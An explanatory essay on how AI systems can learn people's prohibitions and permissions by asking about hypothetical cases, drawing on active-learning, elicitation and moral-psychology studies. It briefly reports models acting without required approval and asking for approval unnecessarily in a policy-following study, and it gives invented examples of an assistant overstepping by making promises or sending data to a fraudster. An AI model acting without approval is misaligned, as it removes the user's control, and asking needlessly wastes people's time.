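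The best question depends on what the system already knows. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), the robot watches demonstrations before it asks anything. The paper proves that, under its model of people, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. In simulations that used volume removal, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the system about as much as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. On the robot arm, three demonstrations helped less than one, probably because good demonstrations were hard to give and poor ones misled the system.

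### Answers get worse close to the boundary

The cases nearest a boundary would be the most informative if people always answered correctly, but they are also the hardest to judge. Suppose the hospital robot knows that the closest it may come to a patient is one of two distances, one below 50 cm and one above. It asks the nurse whether it may pass at 50 cm, and she answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/5)), where *d* is the distance in centimetres between the case and the true limit.

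| Possible limits | Chance of a correct answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or 70 cm | 98% | 0.87 |
| 40 or 60 cm | 88% | 0.47 |
| 45 or 55 cm | 73% | 0.16 |
| 47.5 or 52.5 cm | 62% | 0.04 |

If the nurse never made a mistake, every row would show a gain of 1 bit. Asking about an easier case doesn't solve the problem, because the nurse would almost certainly forbid 20 cm whether the limit was 45 or 55 cm, so the answer would hardly help the robot decide between them.

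Once the gap is small, halving it cuts the information in each answer by about three-quarters, so the robot needs about four times as many answers. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, with noisy numerical answers, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the boundary. For a case considered alone, at 95% confidence, their lower bound is about 4 answers if the case lies one standard deviation of the noise from the boundary, and about 424 if it lies a tenth of a standard deviation away.

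Repeating a question is the simplest remedy for wrong answers. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94% of the time. Reaching 99% takes 13 answers. Each repetition adds less information than the one before, because it partly duplicates earlier answers. Three answers provide 0.59 bits, only about twice as much as one. Repetition also corrects only random errors, so a nurse who misjudges what 50 cm looks like may give the same wrong answer all 13 times.

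The robot can also space its questions more widely and accept a less precise boundary. If the true limit is 50 cm, the nurse will answer questions about 30 cm and 70 cm correctly 98% of the time. The robot can then treat anything closer than 70 cm as prohibited. This takes few questions but gives up 20 cm of permitted space. The lost space doesn't matter in a wide corridor, but it may block the robot's route through a narrow one.

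Spacing matters in comparisons as well. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people have trouble comparing options that are nearly identical, but also options that are so different that they have little in common. In their model, the error in judging each option grows with its squared distance from the person's ideal. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the squared distances of the better and worse options, the person chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), where

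*f* = (*D*₂ − *D*₁) / (σ√(*D*₁² + *D*₂²))

and σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the household robot's ideal speed is either 4 or 6 m/s, with equal probability, and σ is 0.4:

| Options | Chance of a correct answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 67% | 0.08 |
| 4 or 6 m/s | 92% | 0.61 |
| 0 or 10 m/s | 78% | 0.24 |

The method centres the two options on the system's best guess, so that both answers are equally likely. It separates them along the direction where the system is most uncertain, then searches for the best distance between them. This avoids comparing a large pool of ready-made questions.

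But the model overestimates how well people can make fine distinctions. Its predictions depend only on the ratio between the distances, so if the ideal were either 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, it would again predict 92% accuracy for a choice between those two speeds, even though people couldn't tell them apart. Near a boundary, the model would need a smallest noticeable difference, like the one Bıyık and colleagues use for "about equal".

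An explanation can make a question easier without changing the cases. In the 2020 study, one participant said it was hard to see what the comparisons were about. Merker and colleagues have their robot tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. The robot then assumes that the person ignores everything else, so it can learn nothing from a pair of movements that don't differ in that feature. In their user study, these explanations significantly improved what the robot learned. Starting from a better estimate of what it already knew also helped significantly, and each change increased the benefit of the other. Directing attention this way is risky when the robot is learning what is forbidden, because a person who is watching how close a knife comes to somebody may overlook the hot stove beside it.

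### When to stop asking

Because every question takes up somebody's time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, in bits, from each question's information gain. The robot stops asking as soon as every available question's penalty exceeds its expected gain. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the hospital robot would still ask when the limit might be 45 or 55 cm, but not when it might be 47.5 or 52.5 cm.

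The cost can also reflect how hard a question is to understand. In one test, the researchers gave a lower cost to questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature. They set the overall cost level using 100 simulated users and tried the rule on 100 others, where it stopped close to the point with the best balance between information and cost. With real people, designers still have to decide how many bits a minute of a nurse's time is worth.

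The 2019 paper proves that this stopping rule is optimal, but the proof assumes that the later questions are fixed in advance. An agent that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better. Suppose one of two hospital rooms is occupied, and the robot doesn't know which. Only the occupied room can be off limits, and there is an even chance that it is. Asking which room is occupied gains 1 bit. Asking whether room 1 is off limits gains 0.81 bits, because the answer is yes only a quarter of the time. If these questions cost 1.01 and 0.82 bits, the rule stops the robot before it asks either one. But once the robot knows which room is occupied, asking whether that room is off limits gains 1 bit, so the two questions together gain 2 bits and cost 1.83.

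The 2019 paper claimed that picking the most informative question each time would come close to the best possible sequence, but the 2020 paper says that choosing questions by information gain has no such guarantee. Choosing one question at a time remains the practical method because planning whole sequences is usually too hard to compute.

### A bit that changes no decision

An answer can provide a full bit of information without improving the agent's decisions. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in those decisions from hearing the answer. Suppose the hospital robot doesn't know whether the closest acceptable distance is 45 or 55 cm. If the corridor lets it pass at 100 cm with no delay, the answer has no value. If the robot must either pass at 50 cm or take a detour that adds two minutes, a reliable answer saves two minutes half of the time, or one minute on average.

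An uncertain answer may not help by itself, even when the decision matters. Suppose the nurse is right 80% of the time, and the robot may pass only if it is at least 95% sure that passing is acceptable. One yes makes it 80% sure, two make it 94% sure, and three make it 98% sure. The first answer provides 0.28 bits of information but can't change the route, while three answers together can. A robot that judged each question only by whether its answer could change the route would therefore never ask the first one.

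The ideal measure is often impossible to compute because, as Reddy and colleagues note, it would require averaging over every trajectory the agent might follow after learning from the answer. They also assume that the system doesn't know where the agent will work. ReQueST's four kinds of clips partly substitute for this calculation.

Another substitute is to seek only information that helps choose between plausible policies. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food but has time for only a few steps. It doesn't know how much its user likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

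The method first finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then chooses the question that reduces this uncertainty most. Suppose an agent collects the cherry and the apple on one route, and the cherry and the corn on the other, and the value of each food has a variance of 1. The cherry's value cancels out, so the difference in value between the routes has a variance of 2. Learning the cherry's exact value would not change this variance, but learning the apple's would reduce it to 1.

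In two simulated tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The researchers measured how far its total reward fell short of the best possible after 20 questions:

| How the system chose questions | Shortfall, swimming robot | Shortfall, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about rewards | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most information about the choice of policy | 2.4 | 2.2 |
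| The same, with the list of policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions that gave the most information about rewards did no better than asking at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. The new method concentrated on the places that mattered for the robot's next improvement. It took about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the others. On standard movement tasks it did better on average, but on a few it did worse than asking at random. Programs answered all the questions.

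In their 2022 paper, Lindner and colleagues apply this idea to prohibitions. The agent knows how much reward each option would bring but not which options are permitted. It doesn't ask about an option once it is confident that the option is permitted or prohibited, or that a permitted alternative would earn more. In one test, adding irrelevant options left the number of questions the agent needed almost unchanged, but increased the number needed when questions were chosen at random.

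They also tried a method that tests only options it already knows to be permitted. It got stuck on nearly all of their problems because it couldn't cross a prohibited region to find permitted options on the other side. Hypothetical queries can cover prohibited options too, so they don't have this restriction.

However, the method needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers in a simulated driving task to guarantee that it had found the best permitted way to drive. Using narrower confidence ranges than the theory requires cut this to about 1,000, which would still be a lot to ask a passenger. This removed the guarantee, but the method still found the right answer in every test as long as the ranges weren't too narrow.

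Questions chosen for one task may leave gaps that matter in the next, like the exterior door that Zhang's robot had no reason to ask about. The 2021 paper acknowledges this and suggests choosing questions for a range of environments. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) does something similar in medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the system picks the pair that should reveal the most about a treatment's effect, averaged over the patients of interest. It builds the pairs from outcomes real patients have had, to keep them realistic. A robot could likewise average over the tasks it expects to perform, but it would still neglect a prohibition that matters only in an unforeseen task.

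## Use a language model to write the cases and questions

A language model can describe a hypothetical case in a sentence, so designers don't need to train a world model, as ReQueST does, or list every feature that might matter, as Zhang's robot requires. Designers can also use it to write questions about rules of conduct, such as whether an office assistant may promise a client a delivery date. A video clip could hardly show whether that promise is acceptable, because that depends on who has the authority to make it. Because the model is trained on a great deal of text, it may also suggest dangers that nobody listed, such as a cat escaping through an open door.

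But words leave out details. Someone who reads that the hospital robot "passes close to a patient" has to imagine the distance, which a clip would show. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well AI models apply moderation rules to images with text, labels some cases "underdetermined" because they don't mention the audience or the purpose. These cases get no verdict until someone supplies the missing context. A model that writes hypothetical queries could likewise check its drafts for missing context before showing them to anyone.

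### From verdicts to a rule

The questioning can run as a loop:

1. The model drafts a case that may lie near the boundary.
2. The person says whether the act would be acceptable, and may add a reason.
3. The model states a simple rule that fits all the answers so far.
4. The model looks for a case that this rule would allow but the person might forbid, and asks about it next.

The third step produces a rule that the person can read and correct, which a reward model doesn't provide. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a tool for groups that write policies together. Users mark cases as allowed or disallowed, and a language model drafts a policy that gives those results. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a model asks people questions such as what they like to drink with a meal, then turns their answers into a numbered list of rules that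 it applies later.

A rule is easier to test if it has a fixed form. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) tells AI models to describe their own safety policies as a default, the conditions for it and any exceptions, and to give concrete criteria instead of saying that context matters. A rule about a person's wishes could take the same form, and each condition or exception would suggest a case to ask about.

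### An illustration: emails an assistant may send

The following dialogue is invented. An office assistant wants to learn which emails it may send without asking its user, a manager.

| Question | Manager's answer | Rule the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague wants to meet on Tuesday and you are free. May I accept? | Yes | It may accept meetings with colleagues when the manager is free. |
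| A client wants to meet on Tuesday and you are free. May I accept? | Yes | It may accept meetings with anyone when the manager is free. |
| A client has lost last month's invoice. May I send it again? | Yes | It may send any routine reply. |
| A client asks if the report will be ready by Friday. The project plan says it will. May I confirm? | No, I decide what we promise clients. | It may send routine replies, except promises of work. |
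| A colleague asks if the report will be ready by Friday. May I confirm? | Yes, she uses the same plan. | It may send routine replies, but must ask before promising work to anyone outside the company. |
| A client asks why you can't meet on Thursday. You have a medical appointment. May I say so? | No, just say I'm busy. | As above, and it must also ask before giving anyone private information. |

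After three answers the rule was too broad, and an assistant that stopped there would have promised the client the report. The manager's reason in the fourth answer was more useful than a bare "no", because it suggested asking about a colleague next. The final rule also goes beyond the answers, since the manager refused to let a client know about the appointment and the model extended the refusal to colleagues. If that extension is wrong, the result is a false prohibition, and the manager has to answer an unnecessary question.

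### The first experiments

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks, which covered which online articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 made up cases for some participants to judge, asked others general yes-or-no questions, and asked a third group open-ended questions. A fourth group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and in the article task two further groups labelled real articles.

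The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, and how quickly this rose during the five minutes. All three kinds of question led to better predictions than knowing nothing about the person, although in the email task only the improvement from made-up cases was statistically significant. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every task, but in the bread task this could have been chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

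The paragraphs also left out more than their writers realized. In the article task, people gave their paragraphs an average of 5.3 out of 7 for how well they covered their preferences, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Specific cases remind people of things they would not have thought to mention. GPT-4 asked one person whether it is okay to steal bread if you can afford it but the shop is closed. The person said no because the thief would damage the shop, a reason that would apply to many other cases.

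*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a smaller role. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles, such as whether they discuss science. A separate statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered to the person and chose the comparison with the highest information gain. GPT-4 then put that comparison into words and wrote two sample articles to illustrate it.

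About 40 people tried each version for five minutes, then chose between two real articles 15 times. The statistical model chose better comparisons than GPT-4 and made better predictions from the same answers. But the results were significantly worse when people had to interpret raw lists of features without GPT-4's wording. People's rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another.

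The list of ten features stayed fixed, so the system could not ask about anything GPT-4 had left out. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang and Zollo, 2025) uses a language model to simulate the answers a person might give, instead of modelling the person's hidden traits directly. The model uses these simulated answers to estimate which question would reduce its uncertainty most. This method did better than the comparison methods at opinion polling and assessing students.

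### Learn what an agent may share

More recent studies use scenarios to ask about permissions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. The system then predicted each person's further decisions by combining a language model, which read the person's earlier decisions, with a method that looked for other people who had answered similarly.

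The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no earlier decisions from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from just one to four tasks improved this by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only if it was highly confident, but this left the remaining cases undecided. People often granted too much or too little access, so a system that correctly predicted someone's answer could still allow access that should be denied.

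Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, use the language model to compare cases and leave the decision to a fixed rule. Each request specifies the data, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or conditions. The system finds earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one of these respects. The language model ranks the two versions, for example by how sensitive the data are, and the system applies a simple test:

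- If the person allowed the more sensitive request, the agent may grant the less sensitive one.
- If the person refused the less sensitive request, the agent must refuse the more sensitive one.
- If no earlier answer settles the matter, the agent asks.

Suppose a user has let the agent give a bank their full Social Security number to open an account. The agent can then give the same bank part of the number for the same purpose without asking again. If the user refused to share the full number, that doesn't settle whether the agent can share part of it, so the agent has to ask.

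The researchers tested this on existing surveys of 802 people about smart homes and education. They gave the system 60 of each person's verdicts and had it predict ten more. They compared it with language models that received the same verdicts and could also answer "undetermined". In the best case, the new method cut the error by 40.6% in identifying requests that people would approve, on a measure that counts both missed approvals and wrongly predicted ones.

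The test's accuracy depends on the rankings. The language model bases these partly on general norms, so if it assumes that someone trusts their family more than their friends when the opposite is true, the logic will extend a permission to the wrong people. When earlier answers conflict, the system follows the majority. Flemings and colleagues mention that it could ask the person instead, which would be better for a prohibition.

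*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes asking such questions when the user first describes a task. For example, a coding agent might ask whether it may open files outside the project folder. Separate security software would then enforce the answers, so the agent couldn't reinterpret them later.

### Questions that miss the decisive case

In the invented dialogue, every email went to someone the manager knew. Suppose the assistant then gets a message from an unfamiliar address, whose sender claims to be the client's new accountant and asks for last month's invoice. Under the final rule this looks like a routine reply, so the assistant may send the invoice to a fraudster, even though the manager would have said no if asked.

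Long interviews can miss decisive cases too. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the interviews:

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
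| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Two AI models from different companies checked the transcripts to find out why. The main check found that in 85% of the wrong predictions, nothing in the interview distinguished the person's choice from the other options. It also looked for relevant evidence in 782 pairings of a person with a dilemma, and found an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. Follow-up questions based on earlier answers were no more helpful than four fixed ones. The interviews did make it easier to guess people's personality types, but they didn't reveal how people would decide.

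Su and colleagues recommend asking about short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions in question. This is sensible, but they haven't shown that it works. Their fixed questions were already somewhat like this, for instance in asking about a time when the person broke a rule, and they didn't improve the predictions.

Language models also have trouble judging when to stop asking questions. The system that asked about drinks stops when its language model judges that it has all the information it needs. If the model doesn't come up with the case of the false accountant, the system will stop without asking about it. In Handa and colleagues' study, GPT-4 sometimes went on too long, and one participant complained that it kept asking exactly the same question.

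### Wording that steers the answer

The assistant could have phrased its fourth question as "The client is waiting and the plan already says Friday, so shall I confirm?" The manager might well have said yes. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's previous answer. A hypothetical query about a case the person hasn't considered must introduce new content, but it can avoid the other two faults and present the facts without arguing for an answer.

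*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that the designers' instructions can also greatly change which questions a model asks. None of the three studies it reviewed reported that an interviewer with a fixed questionnaire invented questions. Designers can therefore reduce the risk of steering by having people check the wording of important questions beforehand, but the model then can't adapt those questions to earlier answers.

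There is little direct evidence about how much a model's questions steer people. One participant in the study by Handa and colleagues said that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda". Li and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing how people judged the test cases after answering GPT-4's questions and after writing a paragraph, and found no difference. This suggests that five minutes of questions didn't change people's views. The wording could still have influenced their answers during the conversation, which a model would use to infer its rule.

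Questions can also make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people a recommendation on everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations followed those preferences but broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the person needed it within one.

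People who had answered questions felt better understood than the others, and they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were more likely to miss a flaw if a question had covered that part of the decision, accepting 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere.

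When the assistant shows the manager its final rule after six questions, the manager may assume that the assistant has understood and may not read the rule closely. The assistant could show a few new emails that the rule would allow and ask whether it may send each one, instead of asking whether the rule looks right.

### A rule that means something else to the model

The manager and the assistant can agree on a rule and still apply it differently. If the assistant tells a client, "We'll aim for Friday", the manager may consider this a promise while the assistant does not.

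People don't always follow their own rules either. One participant in the 2023 study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, participants' written descriptions led to slightly worse predictions than no information, although the difference may have been due to chance.

Small changes in wording can alter how a model applies a rule. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes this problem in content moderation and proposes deciding new cases by comparing them with stored ones instead. Every stored case that is similar enough to the new one counts as a vote, and moderators change the policy by relabelling cases. In the office example, the assistant would keep the manager's six verdicts and compare each new email with them. But it would still have to recognize that "We'll aim for Friday" resembles the promise the manager refused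 to allow, which takes the same judgment as applying a rule.

A system can also use both rules and cases. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), adding earlier decisions to the written rules improved one model's ability to pick the exact rule that applied by 5 to 22 percentage points in three tests. A second model improved much less.

Another remedy is to write near misses into the rule. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models keep to an assigned role, and one of its rules requires an agent to get the user's consent before any sensitive action. The rule states that an agent violates it by asking too vaguely, combining several sensitive actions in one question, or treating approval of something else as consent. The office assistant's rule could likewise state that "We'll aim for Friday" counts as a promise.

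Models apply clear rules fairly cautiously. Pochampally gave models from five families a standing policy and a task. When the policy required approval, they acted without it in 2 of 600 cases. When it allowed them to act, they did so 73.5% of the time and otherwise asked unnecessarily, though this rate varied between tasks. A rule that a model infers from six answers may be much less clear than these policies.

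### When a model answers for the person

Designers could save people's time by having a language model answer the questions on their behalf. Li and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4 play invented people. The simulated answers predicted well which methods would work with real people in the article and email tasks, but not in the bread task.

Models imitate people best where people agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' and people's judgments of real-life moral dilemmas and found that the two matched closely when most people gave the same answer. But people often disagree about cases near the boundary of what is forbidden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in repeats of the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare, models gave almost the same answer every time, while human answers were more mixed. A simulated survey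 might therefore show nearly everyone permitting an act that a third of real people would forbid.

Models also tend to agree more with people who compromise than with people who take a firm position, such as that an act is forbidden whatever its benefits. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and models chose among the two original options of a dilemma and two alternatives, one of which was a compromise. In dilemmas where the model acted as an adviser, GPT-5 chose an alternative 79.5% of the time when people did, but an original option only 50% of the time when people did.

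A small change in a case can greatly change people's judgments without a model picking up the difference. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. The four models it tested rated the two campaigns about equally, although they had matched human judgments on familiar scenarios. All four are now old, and newer models may do better on these examples. But a question near a boundary often depends on a small detail like this.

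A model can reach the same verdict as a person for a different reason. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared people with models on 500 moral cases. The models often reached the same verdict as most people but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. If a stand-in forbids the Friday email because the plan might be wrong, while the manager forbids it because she wants to make such promises herself, they will disagree once the plan is certain.

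Predicting a particular person's answers is even harder. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict 1,000 real people's answers to questions about sharing data. The models had information about each person's experience with AI and general attitude to privacy, and in some cases their age and education. The best model matched the person's answer 40.4% of the time, on questions that mostly used scales with four or five options. Larger models and longer reasoning hardly helped.

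Without information about a person, the models assumed an average user. Accuracy was then about 34% for the people most concerned about privacy, compared with 40% for those with moderate views and experience. An assistant that relied on this assumed user would tend to wrongly conclude that it may share the data of the people who object most.

Past decisions are a better guide than attitudes. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 87% for stand-ins based on what people had previously chosen to share. These stand-ins were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. The two studies used different data and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both give some reason to collect a person's verdicts before trying to predict more of them. Even then, a stand-in is more useful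 for trying out draft questions than for giving permission.

Designers may also get simulated answers without knowing it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared suspected chatbot users with other participants in a survey that asked about drones and privacy. The suspected users were more comfortable with devices capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on data. They may have clicked through the survey without much thought, but even then their answers would make the boundary look more permissive than it is.

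## Find out how far the answers can be trusted

People who take care over their answers can still be wrong about a case they have only imagined. To measure how often this happens, the designers of a system first have to decide what a correct answer should match. Suppose the hospital robot asks a nurse whether it may pass a patient at 20 cm when it is carrying urgent medicine, and she says no. The designers could compare her answer with any of these:

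| Standard | How to check it |
|---|---|
| What she would do herself | Watch her push a trolley past beds on a busy night |
| What she would judge on seeing the real case | Let her watch the robot pass somebody at 20 cm |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Ask again after she has talked to patients and colleagues |

People break rules they believe in, so their behaviour is usually a poor standard for a prohibition. The nurse may pass within 20 cm of a bed when she is in a hurry and still be right to forbid the robot to do it. People's first reactions and considered judgments matter more, although the two can conflict. A nurse may be alarmed to see the robot holding down a patient's arm, then approve when she learns that the patient was about to pull out a drip. Her considered judgment is the better guide here, but it takes longer to get.

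Most experiments use the first standard, because researchers can record behaviour easily. *What we say and what we do* (2012) shows why this can mislead. Its participants decided whether to give somebody electric shocks in return for money. In one study, 20 people believed the shocks were real and 26 only imagined the choice. Overall, people were more willing to hurt somebody when the choice was real. An agent that treated behaviour as the correct answer would conclude that the imagined answers were too strict. It seems more likely that the money tempted people to do something they disapproved of, and in that case the agent should follow what they said.

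### One mouse or five

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), the best-known test of hypothetical moral answers, involved six mice. Students first read ten imaginary trolley-style dilemmas and rated on a five-point scale how appropriate it would be in each to harm one individual to save several.

One to two weeks later, 192 of these students came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to a shock machine. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same scene and said whether they would press the button.

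| | Imagined choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 83 | 192 |
| Did not press, leaving five mice to be shocked | 34% | 16% |
| Change in the odds of pressing for each extra point on the earlier scale | × 2.14 | × 1.35 (possibly chance) |

So the students were about half as likely to hold back when the choice was real. Their earlier ratings predicted what they said they would do about imaginary mice, but not reliably what they did about real ones. Personality measures that usually correlate with answers to such dilemmas, such as empathy, didn't predict the real choice either.

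The earlier ratings did predict how students felt about their choice. For each extra point of approval for harming one to save several, students reported 0.7 points less discomfort and 0.6 points less doubt on seven-point scales. Those who pressed the button also pressed it 1.4 seconds sooner. These feelings may be more relevant than the choice itself to an agent learning a prohibition. The agent is trying to learn whether people find the act acceptable, and their unease while acting is some evidence of that.

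### What the mouse study left open

Four commentaries on the study appeared in 2019. One objection was that the researchers never asked anyone in the laboratory whether pressing the button was right. The researchers compared ratings of what is appropriate in one set of dilemmas with actions in another, so a mismatch could mean either that people's judgments had changed or that people had acted against them. Only a change of judgment would show that a hypothetical query had misled an agent about a boundary.

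One of the few experiments to compare judgments used quiz contestants who stood to lose their winnings. People judged the same kind of sacrifice differently when it was real than when they only read about it. This result is more worrying for hypothetical queries than the mouse experiment is, though only money was at stake.

A second objection was that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another don't show that the two links differ. A direct test found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point and said that the study was far too small for this test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They still thought it somewhat more likely than not that answers about imagined cases predict imagined choices better than they predict real ones, but agreed that the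 evidence was too weak to settle it.

They also argued that the group with real mice was large enough to show that any link was small. But only about 31 students left the five mice to be shocked, so the estimate of 1.35 is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 found for imagined mice. The timing also differed. Students in the imagined condition answered the mouse question right after the ten dilemmas, while the others had one to two weeks to forget or change their minds.

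Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the study used the ratings. Students had rated both options in each dilemma, harming one individual and letting several come to harm, but the main analysis didn't compare the two ratings directly. When Plunkett and Greene subtracted one from the other, they found marginal evidence that the difference predicted the real choice. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction loses information, since a person who approves of both options gets the same score as one who condemns both. An agent that records only which option a manager prefers loses the same information, and when she condemns both, it will wrongly infer that she permits one of them.

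Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that moral judgments are worth studying whether or not they match behaviour. Few people ever face a dilemma like this, but everyone judges those who do. A person who answers an agent's query is in much the same position, because they will judge the agent's actions rather than act themselves.

The direction of the difference also varies. In an earlier experiment, participants could shift a loss of meals from five children in a Ugandan orphanage to one other child. When the choice was real, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants did so, but 91% and 73% said they would in an imagined version. People were more reluctant in reality, the opposite of what happened with the mice. Bostyn and Roets point out that the experiment had provided the meals, so the children gained something whatever happened, and that the children were far away. These differences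 may explain the reversal. But designers who wanted to correct imagined answers would first have to know which kind of case they had.

### Real shocks to people

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues then used people instead of mice, and real shocks instead of pretend ones. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024) reports results from 438 participants, and the published version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), reports two studies with 794 in total. Two volunteers working with the researchers were going to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could do nothing, or have a third volunteer shocked instead.

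This time, answers to traditional imagined dilemmas did predict real choices, to a moderate extent according to the published paper. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers, lead author Bostyn is more cautious. He describes the connection as very modest and compares people's answers to a rough sketch of their choices. It made no significant difference whether participants had to act close up or from a distance, or whether they were men or women.

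Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. According to Bostyn, a person's first choice did not help predict the second. Two-thirds of people could still choose the same way twice by chance if one option was popular. If 77% of people choose one option each time, and the two choices are unrelated, then 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, will switch.

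People had reasons for switching, so it doesn't mean that they answered carelessly. Most wanted to spread the pain fairly, since some volunteers had already suffered and others hadn't. Other switchers thought that two people could bear a shock more easily because they had each other, or didn't want to be responsible for picking a victim. The second choice was therefore a different case from the first, even though the number of people at risk was the same.

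If a hypothetical query leaves out the history, the answer can be correct for the case described but not apply to the actual one. Suppose the hospital robot asks whether it may make one ward wait ten minutes so that two other wards get their medicines on time, and the nurse says yes. If the robot then makes the same ward wait every day, it is relying on an answer about a single delay. It should have said how often the ward had already waited, or asked about repeated delays as a separate case.

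### One answer predicts little about a different rule

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022) put lives at stake rather than mild shocks, without harming anyone. They worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A donation of 380 euros pays to treat five patients, one of whom, on average, would otherwise have died. Participants had to sacrifice one life to save three. About 25% refused, the same share as when the lives were hypothetical.

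This is encouraging for predicting how a whole group would choose, but less helpful for predicting individuals. The same 593 people, mostly students, also played games in which they could do good only by doing something objectionable. In one game, they could trigger a donation of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer by lying to another participant at that person's expense. Other games involved paying a bribe or making a repugnant statement. Between 20% and 44% refused, depending on the game, but the same people seldom refused in different games. A person's choice in the trolley problem had a correlation of only 0.16 with their choice about lying, and no significant correlation with their choice in any of the ten other games.

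Single choices are noisy, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are. But noise can't fully explain the small correlations, because the same people were fairly consistent across six games about sharing money with others. People don't seem to have a general level of strictness that applies to every rule. So an office assistant that learns its manager allows polite excuses to clients has learned very little about whether she would allow it to offer a supplier a gift, and it has to ask about each kind of prohibition separately.

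When imagined and real cases are similar, answers about the imagined ones can help predict real choices years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, retested 301 people who had answered trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new test, the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, shown as money bags on the tracks, and one randomly drawn scenario determined who was actually paid. People who had always chosen to save the most lives in the earlier test were 13 percentage points more likely than others to always save the most bonuses.

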